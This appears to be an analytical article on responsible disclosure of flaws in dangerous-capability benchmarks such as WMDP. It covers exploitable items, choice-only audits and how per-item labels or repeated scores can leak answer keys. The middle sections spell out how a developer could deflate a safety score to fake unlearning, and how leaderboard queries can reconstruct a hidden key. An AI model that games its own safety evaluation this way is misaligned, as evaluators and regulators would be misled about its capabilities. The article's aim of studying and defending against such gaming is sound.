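# Publishing weaknesses in dangerous-capability benchmarks: responsible disclosure and information hazards

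## What these benchmarks decide, and why their flaws are hard to publish

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers and governments use these benchmarks to estimate whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Each question or task is called an item. The answer key lists the correct answers, and the scorer is the program, model or person that marks each response.

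Ordinary benchmarks have the same parts as dangerous-capability benchmarks. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected material. But people interpret the score of a dangerous-capability benchmark differently. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The guide compares an actor's resources to a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. A state laboratory already has many of the rungs and a novice has few, so the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on who uses it.

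Knowledge is only one of those steps. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than those with only the internet. It also cites a 153-person laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work. Written tests are quick to run and easy to repeat, but their scores are weak evidence of whether someone has the practical skill, materials or equipment to do the work.

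### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a public written test of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). They objected that governments and large AI companies kept their own tests private, which left outside researchers with little to work on. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Researchers also use the benchmark to study unlearning, which means training a model to lose one body of knowledge while keeping the rest. They take a fall in the WMDP score as the sign that the unlearning worked.

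A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people that knowledge, so the WMDP team avoided the most hazardous material. They sorted knowledge into what everyone should keep, what is plainly dangerous, and a band in between, and drew their questions from that band. A question might cover a topic closely related to the dangerous knowledge, one component of something harmful only when complete, or a precursor, such as published research that comes before the harmful step. To choose topics, the team mapped how an attacker would proceed in each field, from the first idea or reconnaissance through to use, and wrote questions for those stages. For the last stage in biology, they added nothing on the release of pandemic agents beyond what the historical material already covered.

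The team then filtered the questions, immediately dropping any that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts assessed every question in those subsets. The team also got outside legal advice on whether publication complied with US export controls.

When filtering WMDP, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private held-out set. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning, and found similar accuracy on the private and public questions. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge. The evidence is thin, because they tested only two models and the private questions came out of the same writing process as the public ones. A shortcut that worked on the public questions might well work on the private ones too, and the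 two scores would still agree.

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be safe, because it may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also warned that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model could do well from memory without understanding.

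WMDP has been reported at two sizes. The Center for AI Safety, the research non-profit that led the project, gives 4,157 questions in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. An early version of the paper gives the same total, split into 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives 3,668, which matches the released subsets listed in *ICCU* (1,273 biology, 1,987 cyber and 408 chemistry). The released set is 489 questions smaller, with nearly all of the difference in biology (247) and cyber (238). Percentages on the two sets don't measure quite the same thing, so anyone comparing them needs to know which set each developer ran.

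### What a score decides

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how such numbers enter a decision. Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is its first open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Before release, the company rated Beam "Limited" in each of four categories of severe risk. Under Reflection's Open Safety Framework, that rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. It is a judgement of marginal uplift, that is, of what Beam lets people do that they could not already do.

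| Risk category | Main evidence | Beam's result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Four knowledge tests, two DNA-design tasks, a refusal test and a 20-person trial | Above the human-expert reference on all four knowledge tests |
| Chemical weapons | WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, plus outside testing | 62.4%, in a field that ran from 58.6% to 78.2% |
| Cyber offence | 50 unreleased challenges from the security firm Irregular | 9 of 14 easy challenges solved, and not the single expert one |
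| Loss of control | Tests of how well a monitor can follow the model, and simulated audits in 16 scenarios | No violations on shutdown or oversight, some on persistence and tampering |

Reflection based its biology rating on a lot of evidence, most of it from tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Beam came first of 13 models on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, scoring 61% against an expert reference of 31%. Reflection still chose a rating of "Limited", partly because other open models scored almost as high. It also drew on a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning a laboratory task with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. Reflection concedes that a trial this small has no statistical significance.

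Chemistry had much less. The WMDP chemistry subset was the only benchmark of chemical knowledge in the assessment. The scorer works without any written answer. It shows the model a question *x* and four options, and takes as the model's choice the label, A to D, to which the model assigns the highest probability:

predicted answer = the label ℓ that maximises log *p*(ℓ | *x*)

The score is the share of the 408 predictions that match the answer key, and random guessing would earn 25%. Reflection read Beam's 62.4% as a sign of limited capability. It also cited outside testing, and had commissioned the firm Gray Swan to press the model for operational help in several fields, including chemistry. That kind of test measures whether a model will help under pressure rather than what it knows. The rating also rested on the practical barriers to chemical weapons and how widely available comparable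 models already are. The public benchmark was therefore one of several grounds for the chemistry rating, but the only standard measure of what Beam knows.

The rating compares models, so an error that favoured some over others could change Beam's place among them, while one that raised every score equally would do little damage. The margins are not large. Beam leads the lowest-scoring model by about fifteen questions.

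Reflection is not the only developer to use WMDP in this way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a model called CWM scored 78.1% on the biology subset and 64.6% on chemistry, and concludes that it performs on par with or below similarly capable open models. Qwen3-Coder, the closest model on biology, scored 83.2% on that subset and 65.9% on chemistry. Its chemistry lead is about five questions, well inside the reported margin of error.

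### Two directions of error

A score that is too high raises a false alarm. Li and colleagues suggested that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger closer testing, such as an exercise with biosecurity experts. A model that exceeded the threshold by luck or by a shortcut would waste that effort. A developer might also respond with unlearning, which can remove harmless knowledge too. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, its score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

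A score that is too low gives false reassurance, and mundane problems can cause one. Reflection found that on three of its biology tests, some models copied a stray symbol from the instructions into their answers, and the scorer then treated clear answers as missing. The company corrected the scorer for every model and reported the fix. On the same three tests, a model that knew the answer but declined to give it would get the same mark as a model that did not know. Weak supporting software can also lower a score, and Reflection acknowledges that a better set-up could have materially raised Beam's cyber results. For an open-weight model, a score that is too low is harder to repair than one that is too high, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

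An exploitable item is one that a model can pass without the capability under test, and researchers have found many of WMDP's biology items to be exploitable. Such items inflate scores and can hide differences between models. Consider a hypothetical benchmark of 100 four-choice items, 30 of them exploitable. A model that passes those 30 and answers half of the other 70 correctly scores 65%. A model that knows nothing, passes the same 30 and guesses at the rest scores about 47%, which looks like substantial knowledge. The models are 25 points apart on the 70 sound items, but only 17 or 18 points apart on the full benchmark. Inflated scores can also lead to false reassurance, because once people know that scores run high, a developer with a dangerous model can blame its result on the flawed items.

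### When the flaw is the hazard

Evaluators therefore need to know about flaws, and publishing is the obvious way to tell them, but a true and useful finding can also do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this problem its standard name and defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The hazards it lists include specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence; general ideas, which can create risk even without details; and drawing attention to something that is already public.

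People who build these tests already try to keep the test materials from becoming hazards themselves. The WMDP team filtered its questions. For the novice trial, Reflection and the consultancy that helped it write the marking scheme left several key steps out of it.

A flaw in a benchmark is a less familiar case. Nobody could build a weapon from a list of exploitable items, which need not contain any biology, but someone could use it for evaluation gaming, which means raising or lowering a score without a matching change in capability. A government or customer would then rely on a score that no longer reflected the model's capability.

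Software security has dealt with a similar problem for decades, and its three disclosure models serve as a starting vocabulary:

- **Full disclosure**: the finder publishes all the technical details at once, so that the vendor, the users and any attackers learn of the flaw together.
- **Coordinated disclosure**: the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and informs the public later, on agreed terms. The agreed period in between is the embargo.
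- **No disclosure**: the finder keeps the flaw from the public indefinitely, whether or not the vendor hears of it.

A benchmark's maintainers are in the position of a software vendor. Its users are the developers who run the test and everyone who relies on the published scores. An attacker could be a company that wants its safety report to look better, and that company may also be one of the users.

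Suppose a research team has marked each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP as exploitable or sound. CWM's biology score is about five points below its nearest rival's, and outsiders want to know whether the gap reflects knowledge of biology or use of shortcuts. If the team publishes only the number of exploitable questions, readers learn that the scores are unreliable but cannot correct them. If it publishes the label for every question, anyone with the models' answers can recompute the scores on the robust subset, the questions that remain after the exploitable ones are dropped. But the labels would also show a developer which questions to target to change a model's score without changing its knowledge. If the team publishes nothing, the next safety report will quote an uncorrected score, and its readers will have no reason to doubt it.

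## When a test item counts as exploitable

A test item counts as exploitable when a flaw in the item itself lets a model without the capability under test pass more often than it would by guessing. The flaw might be in the wording of the options or in the way the scorer checks that one answer. Passes due to luck or memorization do not count, since a model that knows nothing will pass a four-option question one time in four, and a model that has seen the answer key can pass any question, however well written.

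Items other than multiple-choice questions can also have this problem. For example, a task might ask for a program that sorts a list of names, but check it with a list already in alphabetical order. A program that returns the list unchanged would pass.

Other defects distort scores too, and they need different repairs. None of these examples comes from a real benchmark.

| Defect | Example | Effect on the score |
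|---|---|---|
| Exploitable item | A question asks why bakers rest their dough. Three options are two words long, and the right one is a careful sentence about gluten. | People who have never baked gain the mark |
| Wrong answer key | A question asks for the capital of Australia, and the key lists Sydney. | Anyone who answers Canberra loses the mark |
| Ambiguous question | A question asks whether Canada or India is larger, without specifying area or population. | Anyone who reads it differently from its writer loses the mark |
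| Contaminated item | A question asks how many steps a village lighthouse has, and a fan site has posted the quiz with its answers. | A model trained on that site gains the mark, and other models do not |
| Scorer flaw | The scorer reads only the first letter of a reply, so it rejects "The answer is B" on every question. | Any model that writes full sentences loses marks throughout |

Wrong keys and ambiguous questions mostly lower scores, while exploitable and contaminated items raise them. A wrong key lowers capable models' scores the most, because they are more likely to give the right answer and have it marked wrong. A maintainer can correct a key or reword a question and keep the item, but an exploitable item usually needs new options, and a contaminated one must be replaced to test a model that has memorised it. Repairing a flaw in the scorer fixes every item at once. Researchers who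 audited benchmarks with a tool called BenchJack found that most flaws affect either a single task or all of them.

WMDP's maintainers corrected several kinds of defect in spring 2024, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In March they changed the cyber questions because of a problem with the random ordering of the options. In April they fixed formatting and character encoding, and removed some cyber questions that were too long to run conveniently and some biology questions that had too little bearing on misuse. Those removals probably explain most of the fall from 4,157 questions to 3,668.

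Refusals can also lower a model's score on sound items. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions (seven or eight in each subset).

### The audit in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, to see whether the models would stay ignorant of it. They needed to know how much of a WMDP biology score came from knowledge, because a high score could mean either that the filter had failed or that the model was finding correct answers some other way. They had reason to suspect the latter was possible, since always choosing the longest option scored 46%.

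They then audited all 1,273 biology questions with a choice-only test, in which a model sees the answer options but not the question.

1. They chose three models: Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, both from Meta, and OLMo 2 32B. They included Llama 3.3 because its reported knowledge cutoff, December 2023, falls before WMDP's release in March 2024, so it probably had not memorised the benchmark.
2. They gave each model the options alone. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, against 25% for guessing.
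3. They classed an item as exploitable if all three models got it right. That gave 405 items, or 31.81%.
4. They removed those items and kept the other 868 as a robust subset, which they called WMDP-Bio Robust.

They then tested their own models in the ordinary way, with the questions visible. The strong filter had removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the suspect documents and restored the harmless ones.

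| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 exploitable items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The strong-filter row contains a small inconsistency. Its two group scores add up to 500 correct answers, which is 39.28% of the full set, but the reported figure is 39.91%. The eight-question difference doesn't affect any of the conclusions.

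The filters look less effective when the exploitable items are removed. They lower the score by 12 or 13 points on the full set, but by only about nine on the robust subset. The ranking of the two filters also reverses, though by a margin of only seven questions.

The 30-point gap between the unfiltered model's two group scores could result from how O'Brien and colleagues sorted the items, although they read it as confirmation that the benchmark is full of exploitable patterns. Their rule removes items that three capable models find easy, and a fourth model would probably find many of them easy too, whether or not they contain a shortcut.

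The filtered models' results suggest that knowledge plays some part in scores on the 405 exploitable items. Removing biology text from the training data with the strong filter lowered the score on those items by 24 points, when it should have made little difference if they tested only test-taking skill. On both the exploitable and the robust items, the filter removed about half of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. This isn't conclusive, since a model that has read less biology may also be worse at noticing cues in biological wording.

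O'Brien and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that the filtered models were less familiar with multiple-choice tests. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap stayed about the same.

### What choice-only success shows

A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may have used a cue in the options, remembered the item, or worked out what the question was. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave four open models only the answer options from three standard benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a baseline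 that always picks the most common answer letter. The biggest margin, 33 percentage points, was on HellaSwag. People wrote its right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the right answers may have stood out by their style.

To test for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues showed each model the question but left the options blank, removed them, or made all four identical. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well. Just one result beat the baseline, by a small margin. The test would not have detected memorisation in a model that had learned the questions with the options in a different order.

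They also had models judge each option separately as true or false. A model earned a full mark if it accepted only the right option, and a share of the mark if it accepted others too. If it rejected all four options, it earned a quarter of a mark, the same as for guessing. If it accepted only wrong ones, it earned nothing. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests they had been comparing the options and not just reacting to a suspicious word in one of them.

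In the last experiment, a model wrote the question it thought the options belonged to and then answered that question. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as the choice-only test. The researchers then checked a sample of one model's ARC questions by hand. In 43 cases, the model had chosen the right answer and written a question that one of the options could answer. Its question meant the same as the real one in 42% of those cases but never matched it word for word, which is evidence against memorization. Balepur and colleagues conclude that inferring the question explains some of the success and that cues in the options could explain the rest.

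A choice-only test can therefore flag a sound item. Suppose a baking test offers four complete statements about yeast, only one of them true. A baker could choose it without seeing the question, but someone who knew nothing about yeast could only guess. The item still tests knowledge of baking, even though the question is redundant. Some of the 405 WMDP items may be like this, and removing them would discard good evidence.

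We can't estimate how many from the 42% figure, because it comes from school science questions and an older model, Llama 2. Balepur and colleagues left MMLU out of the hand check because some of its questions need expert knowledge, as do some in WMDP. They found that larger models tended to score higher when given only the answer options, so a stronger panel of auditors would probably flag more items, including more sound ones.

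Balepur and colleagues recommend publishing choice-only accuracy alongside the ordinary score, as a tougher baseline than guessing. For WMDP biology, that baseline was between 50% and 55% for the three audit models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* still used all 1,273 questions in 2026. CWM's score of 78.1% is less impressive against a baseline of 50% than against the 25% expected from guessing.

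### How labels go wrong

Luck alone would explain few of the 405 labels if the three models guessed independently. Each would be right a quarter of the time, so the number of items that all three passed by chance would be at most:

1,273 × (1/4)³ ≈ 20

But models learn from overlapping text, and two of these three came from the same company. If their successes had been unrelated, their actual scores would imply this many items passed by all three:

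1,273 × 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 ≈ 179

The real number was more than twice as high. Genuine cues would produce that kind of agreement because every model could use them, but so would shared guessing habits, even on items with no cue. On 100 cue-free items with four options each, three independent guessers would all pass the same one or two items on average, while three models that always chose the same option as each other would all pass about 25.

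The longest-option result shows why it is hard to label single items as exploitable. In a well-balanced test, the right answer would be the longest option on about a quarter of the items by chance. That would be about 318 of WMDP's biology questions, but the actual figure is about 586. The excess is a defect in the benchmark as a whole, and nobody can tell from a single question whose correct answer is the longest whether it belongs to the expected quarter or to the excess.

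The audit also left exploitable items in the robust subset, because it removed an item only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. As a rough check, subtracting the 405 shared successes from Llama 3.3's published total leaves 291 correct answers on the 868 robust items, or 34%, all without the question. The other two models scored 29% and 27%. Guessing would have produced about 24%, slightly less than a quarter because the audit had already removed the items on which all three models were lucky.

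An attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models gives further evidence of leftover shortcuts. They altered the models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers. This raised scores on the robust multiple-choice items but failed in a format where the model never sees the options side by side. They suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

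One way to deal with exploitable items is to score each answer option separately. The scorer measures the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question, adjusts for length and picks the highest. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense unless the options appear together. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at about chance.

Labels also depend on which models do the labelling. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different screening method, which looks for items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Hu and colleagues rank six models by ability, collect 20 responses from each, and flag an item if the reversal is too large to be explained by chance. They flagged 3.79% of items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one family of models and 28.13% with a mixed group.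 They treat a flag as a reason to inspect the item, not as proof of a defect.

A choice-only label deserves the same caution. O'Brien and colleagues describe no expert review of the 405 items. A reviewer could at least separate items with obvious cues from those that a knowledgeable reader could answer without the question. The team's filtered models could also help. They were trained on little of the relevant biology, so an item they answer correctly from the options alone is more likely to contain a real cue. But at 6.9 billion parameters, they are much smaller than the audit models and might miss cues that a larger model would use.

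### Answers that change with the order of the options

A model's answer can also depend on the order of the options, even when none of them contains a cue. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) measured this effect in September 2026 with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. They presented every WMDP biology and cyber question in four orders, moving the options by one place each time.

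JEV gave different answers on 37.4% of the cyber items and 10.6% of the biology items when the order of the options changed. Some of that was ordinary variation, because answers also differed on 9.2% of cyber items and 2.4% of biology items when the researchers sent each question four times unchanged. Option order therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the instability.

The total scores changed by only 0.8 points on cyber and 1.3 on biology because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. JEV tended to choose the first option when its confidence was low. Among its least confident cyber answers, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was correct in only 21.8% of those cases. Averaging the probabilities over all four orders raised its cyber score from 63.3% to 67.1%.

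This kind of unstable item is not exploitable, because changing the order does not help an ignorant model find the right answer. Evaluators can keep the item and average over several orders. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested a single proprietary model, so the rates could differ considerably for others. They also used only four of the 24 possible orders, so 37.4% is a minimum for JEV. Their result raises a further doubt about the choice-only labels, because O'Brien and colleagues do not mention rotating the options. An item that all three models passed in one order might have survived the audit in another.

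The September audit also reports a score of 80.1% on a set called WMDP-Bio-Robust, compared with 85.2% on the full biology subset. O'Brien and colleagues used the same name for their set of 868 items, but the audit's set has 811. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares describe the 811-item set as a paraphrased version of the biology questions, but they give no source for it and do not cite *Deep Ignorance*. It may consist of reworded questions from the 868 or have a separate origin. Until this is known, scores on the two sets should not be treated as interchangeable.

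### What the auditors published

The 868 items are easier to trace, because O'Brien and colleagues published a great deal. Their appendix prints four of the exploitable questions in full, with the options and answers. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has put its *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The collection includes a dataset of about 1,270 rows that sorts the WMDP biology questions by topic and by whether they contain likely shortcuts, so in effect every item has a public exploitability label. The conference version of the paper (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) links to the code and the same collection.

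EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post says the group felt it could be "relatively transparent about our data and results" because the benchmark tests a proxy for dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. That is a reasonable case for releasing the biology content, but it doesn't address what a developer could do with the labels.

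## What a label on each item gives away

The labels on WMDP's biology questions are already public, but other research teams will have to decide whether to publish labels for other benchmarks. A label shows a reader who has both the question and the answer key where a score is inflated, but it can reveal the answer to a reader who has only the question.

### When the questions and answers are both public

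Li and colleagues released WMDP's answers along with its questions, and Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-made AI tests, packages all 3,668 items so that anyone can install and run them. A label on one of these items can't reveal the answer, which is already public. Labels do show which items test the relevant knowledge and which mostly add marks that a model could earn without it.

A team might hope to publish a robust subset and keep the labels to itself. With a public benchmark this is impossible. Anyone can compare WMDP's 1,273 biology questions with the 868 in WMDP-Bio Robust, and the questions missing from the shorter file are the exploitable ones:

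1,273 − 868 = 405

Rewording the 868 questions would slow the comparison down, but a reader could still match most of them by meaning. The team could also obscure which missing items are exploitable by removing some sound items at random. If it removed 200 sound items, 605 items would be missing and only two-thirds of them would be exploitable, but the test would be shorter and less precise.

A hypothetical example shows how someone could misuse the list. Suppose a model scores 95% on the 405 exploitable items and 70% on the other 868. Its overall score is:

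(0.95 × 405 + 0.70 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 78.0%

The developer then suppresses the model's answers on the 405 items until it does no better than chance on them, and changes nothing else:

(0.25 × 405 + 0.70 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 55.7%

The score has fallen by 22 points, and the model still knows everything that the other 868 items test. A reader who saw only the two totals could take the drop for successful unlearning. An honest correction would simply leave out the exploitable items and report 70%. (The starting score is close to CWM's real result of 78.1%, but that is a coincidence, and nothing suggests that anyone has done this to CWM.)

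The labels account for only a small part of the fall. Because the answer key is public, the developer could suppress any 405 items. If it picked them at random, the score would still drop to about 61%. Choosing the exploitable items lowers the score by about five more points, because the model had been getting a larger share of those right.

The labels also give the developer an excuse, because it could claim that it had only trained the model to stop using shortcuts. But a model that ignored the shortcuts and relied on its knowledge should still get about 70% of those items right, assuming they are as hard as the others, and this model gets 25%.

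Per-item results would expose the trick. The three models trained for *Deep Ignorance* all scored 14 to 30 points higher on the exploitable items than on the robust ones, while the model in the example scores 45 points lower on the exploitable items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a post about applying the statistics of educational testing to AI, points out that a model is behaving strangely if it fails easy items while passing much harder ones, even if its total looks ordinary. A safety report that gives only the total of 55.7% would not look suspicious. To notice the pattern, an evaluator needs the model's answers to individual items or enough access to run the test again.

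### When only the questions are public

Some tests publish their questions but keep the answer key private, so that nobody can train on the answers. In these tests, a label on an item can reveal part of the key.

O'Brien and colleagues named the three models they used to produce their labels for WMDP's biology set, and all three are free to download. If the set's answer key had been private, and the researchers had worked with its holders and published the same labels, an outsider could have given the models the same prompts, seen which options each model chose, and compared those choices with the labels.

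We can measure the leak in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who has no idea which of four options is right is missing log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Under the rule that an item is exploitable only if all three models got it right, there are three possible situations:

| The models' choices | Published label | What the outsider learns | Information |
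|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Exploitable | The shared choice is the right answer | 2 bits |
| All the same | Not exploitable | The shared choice is wrong, which leaves three options | 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.415 bits |
| Not all the same | Not exploitable | Nothing, because the models could not all have been right | 0 bits |

The complete answer key to the 1,273 items holds 2,546 bits. Labels on the 405 exploitable items would give away 810 of those bits, or nearly a third. Labels on items where the models agreed on a wrong answer would give away a little more, but the published figures don't include a count of those items.

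This calculation assumes that the outsider starts with no idea of the answer. When three capable models agree, they are often right, so the outsider would already have a good guess. An outsider who was 80% sure of the shared choice would gain only log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, from a label confirming it.

The effect on a score could be smaller still. Without any labels, a cheat could submit the answers that Llama 3.3 chose from the options alone and score 54.67%. Those answers include the right one for every exploitable item, so labels that confirmed them would add no marks. The labels would help only where all three models had agreed on a wrong answer. The cheat could rule that answer out and guess among the other three, and would be right about a third of the time. With 100 such items, the gain would be about 33 marks, or 2.6 percentage points.

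How much the labels reveal also depends on how they are made. If O'Brien and colleagues had flagged every item that at least two of the three models got right, their labels would have given away more answers, because a flag would also confirm an answer that only two models shared. Keeping the models' names secret would make it harder for an outsider to rerun the models, although they could try the most likely candidates. Labels from expert reviewers leave no models to rerun, but they could still help someone cheat, since a reader who sees a note that the options contain a cue knows to look for one.

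### When the questions are private too

A label on "item 17" means very little to outsiders who have never seen the questions. If the items are numbered randomly, outsiders can learn only how many are exploitable, even from a full list of labels. Numbering the items by topic would also reveal which topics have the most exploitable questions. Li and colleagues could publish labels for their 122 held-out biology questions at little risk if they numbered them randomly.

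But that protection lasts only while the questions stay private, so a team that publishes labels for a private set is relying on nobody leaking it for as long as the test is in use. The questions could leak from an evaluator's files or from the logs of a company whose model was tested. If they leaked without the answer key, the labels already published would begin to reveal answers. If the key leaked too, anyone could use the labels to pick out items, as with WMDP.

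### How repeated scores leak a hidden key

Total scores can reveal a private answer key as well, if someone can get enough of them. Machine-learning contests had this problem long before dangerous-capability benchmarks existed. On Kaggle, which hosts such contests, entrants receive the test cases without the answers, submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt (2015) worked out in *The Ladder* how much those scores reveal.

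On a test made up entirely of yes-or-no questions, a random set of answers will be about half right, but some sets do slightly better by luck. An entrant can identify those sets from their scores. Each one is nearly worthless alone, but combining many of them produces a set of answers that matches the hidden key much more often than chance. The entrant doesn't need to know the subject or even read the questions.

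Blum and Hardt proved that, with *k* submissions scored on *n* items, an entrant can usually beat chance by a margin at least proportional to √(*k*/*n*). Quadrupling the submissions therefore doubles the margin. They also simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final submission scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

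Rounding the scores isn't much of a defence, since the result holds as long as each reported score is within 1/√*n* of the true one. For a test with 1,273 items that is 2.8 percentage points, so scores rounded to a whole percentage would still leak. Blum and Hardt's proof covers only yes-or-no questions. A four-option test should leak more slowly, though four is still a small number of options. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) includes an experiment on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, in which the attack worked better when fewer possible answers remained for each image.

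To see how many scores it would take to recover an entire key, consider the private-key version of WMDP biology again. An exact total can take 1,274 different values, from 0 to 1,273, so it carries at most log₂ 1,274 ≈ 10.3 bits. Recovering all 2,546 bits would therefore take at least 247 exact scores. *The advantages of multiple classes* also gives a limit in the other direction. For a test with *n* items and *m* options, when *n* is much larger than *m*, a suitable set of submissions exists whose size is on the order of:

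*n* ln *m* / ln(*n*/*m*)

For 1,273 items with four options each, this comes to about 306, up to a constant factor. In principle, a few hundred exact scores might be enough to reconstruct the whole key, but the proof shows only that suitable submissions exist and doesn't provide an easy way to find them.

Such attacks have worked in practice. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes one that achieved a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard of a Kaggle contest in cervical cancer screening. The contest scored entries by log loss, which measures how close each predicted probability is to the truth and so reveals more than a count of right answers. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) covers AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.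 An entrant who has an accurate model and knows how common each answer is can use the AUC score to determine a few individual answers with certainty.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so most attempts teach the entrant almost nothing. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the largest error grows no faster than (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses the submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions could increase the gain from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard tenfold, but it raises the Ladder's error limit by only about a quarter.

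The Ladder also worked on ordinary data. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a past Kaggle contest with 200 teams, and the rankings nearly matched Kaggle's own. That contest had shown little sign of inflated scores, which suggests that entrants who aren't trying to extract the key don't usually extract much of it by accident. The protection is weaker against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

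A dangerous-capability benchmark would need a modified Ladder. The original is designed to track the highest score so far, so it would keep showing that score to researchers who test unlearning, who need to know when a score has dropped. They could run it in reverse, so that it reports only meaningful drops.

This leak will be small for most evaluators. Scoring ten versions of a model reveals at most 103 bits, or 4% of the key. The exploitability labels contain 810 bits, and it would take at least 79 exact scores to reveal that much. But if a team withheld its labels and offered to calculate robust-subset scores for anyone who asked, it would have the same problem as Kaggle, because the scores would leak the labels.

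### Item-level data that researchers already publish

Many researchers publish far more detail than an exploitability label, for reasons unrelated to exploitability. They want to find out which items are too easy, which ones distinguish between models, and whether a shorter test would be enough. For that they need what Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where each entry shows how that model did on that item.

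Stanford AIMS Lab collects these tables in *measurement db*, which lists 92.1 million responses by 781 AI systems to items from 270 benchmarks. One entry contains WMDP results from a project called The Elicitation Game, which recorded how models answered under several techniques for overcoming refusals. The entry covers 2,960 items and 14 systems, and includes the original questions. Another records which hacking challenges in NYU CTF Bench were solved by each of 15 submissions, and includes step-by-step logs of the attempts. Those logs could be much more useful to someone preparing a model for the test than a note that a challenge has a flaw.

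Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval* covers 183 language models and 84,327 items, with results for 37% of the model-item pairs. It shows the share of models that solved each of its sample items. These solve rates are a poor substitute for exploitability labels, because an item that nearly every model passes may contain a shortcut or may just be easy. But they would still help someone decide which items to check for shortcuts.

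If the answer key is private, right-or-wrong marks for a model that anyone can rerun reveal more than the labels do. A reader can rerun the model to get its answers, then use the marks to see which were correct. Each right answer reveals 2 bits, and each wrong one reveals 0.415 bits. Llama 3.3 chose correctly from the options alone on about 696 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The table compares what could be published for the hypothetical version with a private key, again assuming that the reader starts with no idea of the answers.

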